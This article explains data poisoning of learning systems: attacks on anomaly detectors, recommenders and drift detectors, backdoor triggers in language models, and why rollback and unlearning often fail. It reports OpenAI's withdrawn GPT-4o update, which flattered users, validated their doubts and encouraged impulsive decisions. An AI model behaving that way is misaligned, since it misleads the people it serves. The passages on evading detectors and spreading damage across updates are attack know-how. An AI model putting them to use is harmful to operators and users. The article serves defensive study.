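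D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If only n requests count at any time, each new one displaces an old one and the steps do not shrink. Every poisoned request moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, so

D = i/n

For n = 1,000, the attacker needs this many poisoned requests:

| Distance to move the centre | All data count | Only 1,000 requests count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
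| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

A detector that never forgets is much harder to move a long way, but it also adapts slowly when honest traffic changes. Suppose a website changes its software and honest requests shift slightly. A detector that has averaged a million requests needs another million to get halfway to the new centre. With a fixed n of 1,000, it gets halfway after about 700. The first row of the table shows that a long memory gives almost no protection when the attacker only needs to move the detector a short distance.

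A detector remains vulnerable even if each new request replaces the most similar old one, a rule that might be expected to keep the remembered requests varied. Kloft and Laskov found that the attacker's progress under this rule was still linear, and that it became faster as the number of features grew. They also tested the rule on real web traffic, with a detector that remembered 250 requests and an attacker who controlled all new data. For each of 20 exploits, the attacker succeeded with fewer than 90 poisoned requests.

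### The pull of honest traffic

Attackers usually share the stream with honest users, and then there is a limit that patience cannot overcome. Let a share ν of the new requests be poisoned, and suppose the centre has already moved by D. A poisoned request moves it forward by 1/n of a radius. An honest request, which on average lies at the original centre, pulls it back by D/n. The expected change per request is therefore

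ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and the expected displacement never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. For ν = 5%, the limit is 0.053 radii. The attacker would have to supply 75% of the data to move the centre by three radii. The one-parameter spam filter stopped moving for the same reason.

The limit does not depend on n, the number of requests that count, but the centre takes longer to reach it when n is larger. With ν = 5%, the centre covers half of the 0.053 radii in about 730 requests when n = 1,000, and in about 73,000 when n = 100,000. A larger n also makes the centre fluctuate less, so an attacker is less likely to succeed by luck.

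This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every honest request. But the detector rejects requests outside its radius, and once the attacker has moved the centre, these include some honest requests on the side it moved away from. They no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up.

To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov add a stopping rule. The operator monitors the share of honest requests that trigger an alarm. If this exceeds a threshold α, the operator restores a safe earlier state and switches learning off for a while. With this rule, the expected displacement is at most

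(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before. If the operator tolerates false alarms on 2.5% of honest requests, the figure rises to 0.080 radii.

### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov estimated the share of traffic an attacker would need in practice, using 2,950 honest requests recorded at a German research institute and 20 types of exploit generated with Metasploit, a security-testing tool. They set the radius so that about 0.1% of honest requests would trigger an alarm. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond that radius. By the formula ν = D/(1 + D), an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get the exploits accepted.

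They checked the highest of these figures, a critical share of 15.2%, by simulation. That exploit failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%, as the theory predicted. The 0.5% threshold for false alarms is less well supported, because they estimated the false-alarm rate from 500 honest requests, and 0.5% of these is between two and three. A real operator would need a much larger sample. The paper suggests storing new data for about 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate, before the detector learns from any of it.

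Kloft and Laskov expect that supplying such shares of the traffic would be too expensive on a highly visible site, but that depends on the site's size. If it receives a million honest requests a day, an attacker would have to send between 58,000 and 179,000 more, or at most about two per second, which one computer can easily do. The attacker also needs a high share only among the requests the detector currently uses. If it uses the last 1,000 and honest traffic nearly stops at night, an attacker could have supplied most of them by morning.

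The proof also assumes that the average of the honest data stays at the original centre, although the main reason to let the detector forget old data is that this average can change. If honest traffic changes, more honest requests trigger alarms, and the stopping rule restores an older centre that fits even worse. An attacker who knows the rule could also try to trigger it to stop the detector from learning about a new threat.

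### Recommenders that forgive bad ratings

Systems that learn by trial and error, such as recommenders that use UCB, face a similar trade-off. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents an algorithm whose losses grow only in proportion to the amount of manipulation. One of its examples is click fraud, where bots repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, so that it looks unpopular.

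They measure manipulation by C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any reward in that round. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so hiding one click in each of 100 rounds gives a C of 100. They measure the damage by regret, the total reward the algorithm misses by not always choosing the best option. Let K be the number of options, T the number of rounds, and Δ the gap between the best option's average reward and that of another option.

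The starting point is active arm elimination, which tries all options in turn and drops one for good when its average is clearly below another's. After N trials of an option, the uncertainty in its average is about √(log T / N). An attacker who corrupts the first few trials can get the best option dropped.

If the operator knew C, it could add C/N to the uncertainty so that manipulation of up to C would not get the best option dropped. But the operator would lose an amount proportional to C even when nobody attacked.

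The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues avoids this by running several copies of the elimination method, called layers. In each round it picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and only that layer learns from the result. The attacker cannot know which layer will receive a corrupted reward. If C is 1,000, layer 10 runs about once in 1,024 rounds and receives about one unit of corruption on average, which it can tolerate. The fast layers, which are picked often, give a quick provisional answer. When a slower layer drops an option, all faster layers must drop it too. Nobody has to know C in advance, because for any realistic amount of corruption, some layer is slow enough to tolerate it.

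The fast layers may prefer a bad option until a slow layer corrects them, and the slow layer takes a long time because it seldom runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the resulting regret is at most about

KC · Σ 1/Δ + Σ 1/Δ

where the sums run over the inferior options. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reduced this to about

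KC + Σ 1/Δ

Suppose there are ten options, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1 per round, and C is 100. The older bound is about 90,000 and the newer one about 1,090. Choosing a bad option a million times in a row would lose 100,000 relative to always choosing the best, so the older bound is nearly useless in this example.

The newer algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an option permanently. It works in epochs, each typically about four times as long as the last. In each epoch it tries every option a number of times proportional to 1/Δ², using its estimate of Δ from the previous epoch only. An option that seems worse by 0.5 gets a twenty-fifth as many trials as one that seems worse by 0.1. If an attacker has made a good option look bad, the next epoch's trials can show that it is good.

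Both algorithms' caution worsens their performance on honest data. The bound for the method of Lykouris and colleagues is larger than UCB's by a factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. BARBAR's bound is nearly as good as UCB's in theory, but the proof uses large constants. With ten options, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm picks options at random throughout the first epoch, which lasts about 123,000 rounds. An operator could choose smaller constants, but the proof would not cover them.

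No algorithm can avoid losses proportional to C. If an attacker makes a perfect option and a worthless one look identical for the first C rounds, any algorithm can only guess between them and will lose about C/2. Lykouris and colleagues also proved that an algorithm with the usual logarithmic regret on honest data must, for some values of C, lose an amount proportional to C under attack.

These guarantees again assume that the true averages never change. BARBAR's epochs keep getting longer, so it would be slow to detect that a popular song had gone out of fashion. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) extends the approach to recommenders that show a ranked list instead of a single item.

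### Poisoning or genuine change?

Changes in the data that a system learns from are called concept drift. Many online-learning systems use a drift detector, which typically monitors the model's error rate. When errors increase, the system starts storing recent examples. If errors increase further, it replaces the model with a new one trained on those examples. Kloft and Laskov's rule responds to much the same evidence in the opposite way, by going back to an older model. Which response is right depends on whether malicious users caused the change.

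*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes how attackers can exploit drift detectors. A burst of poisoned examples while the data is stable can make the system discard a good model and train on the attacker's data. During a genuine change, poisoned examples that contradict the change can delay the system's adaptation. If the operator pays experts to label unusual examples, the attacker can use up the budget even if the experts recognise every poisoned one.

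Isolated false examples may look like ordinary noise. Korycki and Krawczyk consider poisoned examples more dangerous when they form a consistent pattern of their own, because outlier tests then miss them.

Their own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical examples. If its reconstructions of recent batches get steadily worse, the data have probably changed. To make the detector harder to poison, they limit the influence of extreme examples on its training and ignore features that look corrupted.

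They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, including network attacks and readings from physics experiments. In one series of tests they gave 5% to 25% of the examples random wrong labels, and in another they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 examples each. Their detector was the most robust on all 12 streams in both series. With the standard detectors, the models' accuracy often fell towards that of guessing. The size of the differences is hard to interpret, because the paper defines its robustness score as a loss but treats higher values as better. The attacks did not adapt to the new detector, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies it.

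Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a genuine change becomes more and more common in the stream, while poisoned examples remain a small part of it and may come and go. Waiting to see whether a change lasts is a sensible defence against a short attack, but a patient attacker can sustain the change. Hu and Duan showed that a steady malicious shift can be statistically identical to a genuine one.

A single large jump in the model may occur because a poisoned dataset corrupted a good model or because an honest dataset corrected a corrupted one. For attacks that affect only a few datasets, Hu and Duan use two consecutive updates to calculate a score that cancels the influence of everything earlier. If the score is high, one of the last two datasets is suspect, and the system rejects the flagged dataset and leaves the model unchanged.

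Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, also look for poisoned datasets by examining how each dataset changes a model's weights. They found that an attacker who could alter only one dataset in a series, and knew nothing about the model, could still make the model worse at both old and new tasks.

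Drift alarms alone are poor evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) trained several classifiers on a stream of network traffic and counted the alarms from a common drift detector. For one classifier, alarms rose from 0 on clean data to 15 when 40% of the labels were wrong, but for another there were 13 in both cases. The second classifier's accuracy also stayed at 94.2%, probably because it put all the traffic into the largest class and had learned nothing that wrong labels could damage.

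An attacker may also be able to avoid setting off alarms. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructs data streams that change without triggering common detectors. Operators can use statistics to detect a change, but finding its cause usually requires someone to look at the examples and compare them with information from outside the stream. If a spam filter suddenly receives thousands of reports about a bank's emails, for example, the bank can confirm whether it sent them.

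### Testing an update before everyone gets it

Operators who release new versions at intervals can test each one before it reaches the public. They can check it on examples that didn't come from users, let experts try it, and release it to a small group of users first. These tests can reveal the effect of poisoned examples even when operators can't identify the examples themselves.

Small trials are better at detecting general damage than targeted damage. Suppose a bad update raises the share of responses that users rate badly from 2% to 2.2%. The operator needs about 80,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Suppose instead that the update teaches the model one false claim about a product that comes up in one conversation in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations has only a 10% chance of including one about that product, and the user might not notice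 that the answer is false.

Attackers can also spread the damage over many updates. If the operator accepts a drop in accuracy of 0.1 percentage points as noise and releases a new version every two hours, an attacker could lower accuracy by 1.2 points in a day without any version failing the test. Comparing each version with both its predecessor and a fixed older version would reveal the decline. But if legitimate users' behaviour has changed, the older version is no longer a fair standard.

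### The flattering GPT-4o update

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that misleading ratings can pass such tests even without an attack. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

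Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with safety tests that focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The automated tests generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. However, some experts who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the experts' impressions and released the update.

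The trial with users was a weak check because it partly measured what the model had learned to maximise. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' ratings and preferences. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too. An attacker with many accounts could exploit this by rating the same false answers highly in both training and the trial, if enough of the accounts were in the trial group. A test is more independent if its questions and correct answers come from someone other than the users.

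OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company reduced it by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. So a fault that was obvious to many users still affected them for several days. People would probably take much longer to notice a poisoned answer to a rare question.

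Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for flattery, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try new versions earlier. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change might also make dishonest ratings less effective, since an attacker would have to keep accounts active for longer.

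### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version of the system, removes the effects of recent poisoned data without anyone having to find it, but it also discards what honest users have contributed since. A spam filter rolled back three weeks would fail to recognise scams that appeared in that time.

After rolling back to an earlier version, the operator can recover what the system learned from honest users by removing the poisoned examples from the stored data and repeating the training since that version. If updates are weekly and the attack began three weeks ago, the operator has to repeat three updates rather than train a new model. This works only if the operator has kept the old versions and the data, and can tell which data to remove. An operator that has deleted the link between ratings and accounts, as Anthropic does for privacy, cannot simply exclude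 everything from a known attacker.

Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if the operator has identified only some of the poisoned examples, because the new model learns the same behaviour from the rest. Retraining on the same log immediately after a rollback can therefore bring the problem back.

### Removing poison from a trained model

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular examples from an existing model without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received an exact list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

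The researchers tested an image classifier and a small language model, GPT-2, which judged whether film reviews were positive. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, while others caused errors chosen by the attacker or planted a trigger. Another type added tiny random changes to the examples, which did no visible harm but left a measurable trace in the model. No method removed every type of poison, and a method that worked on one model could fail on the other.

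A general loss of accuracy was the easiest damage to repair. When 2.5% of the training images were poisoned, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%. Further training on the clean images alone raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. Another method, which retrained only the last layers from scratch, lowered accuracy to 43.3%, and some others reduced the classifier to random guessing. Further training on clean data typically failed against attacks that caused one chosen error. Overall accuracy still looked normal in these cases, so an operator who checked only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

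Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so a short repair cannot fully bring it back. The poisoned examples also move it in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, much as most emails had no effect on the spam filter's weight for a miracle cure.

A common test for unlearning uses the model's errors to infer whether it trained on a particular example. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but traces of the random changes remained. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) adds that, after unlearning, a model can differ detectably from a retrained one even when all the data were clean.

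Later work has concentrated on attacks that the operator only partly understands. Schoepf and Foster improved a method that weakens the parts of a model that matter most to the known poisoned examples. Their version removed more of the poison when only some of it had been identified, and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. For language models, *RapidUn* (2025) tests triggers absent from the examples to be removed, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) aims to remove triggers that nobody has identified.

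Attackers can also slow down the repair. Some unlearning methods take longer to remove some examples than others. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply data chosen to be slow to remove and then ask the operator to delete it. Privacy laws may oblige the operator to comply, so the attacker can waste the operator's computing time without making the model less accurate.
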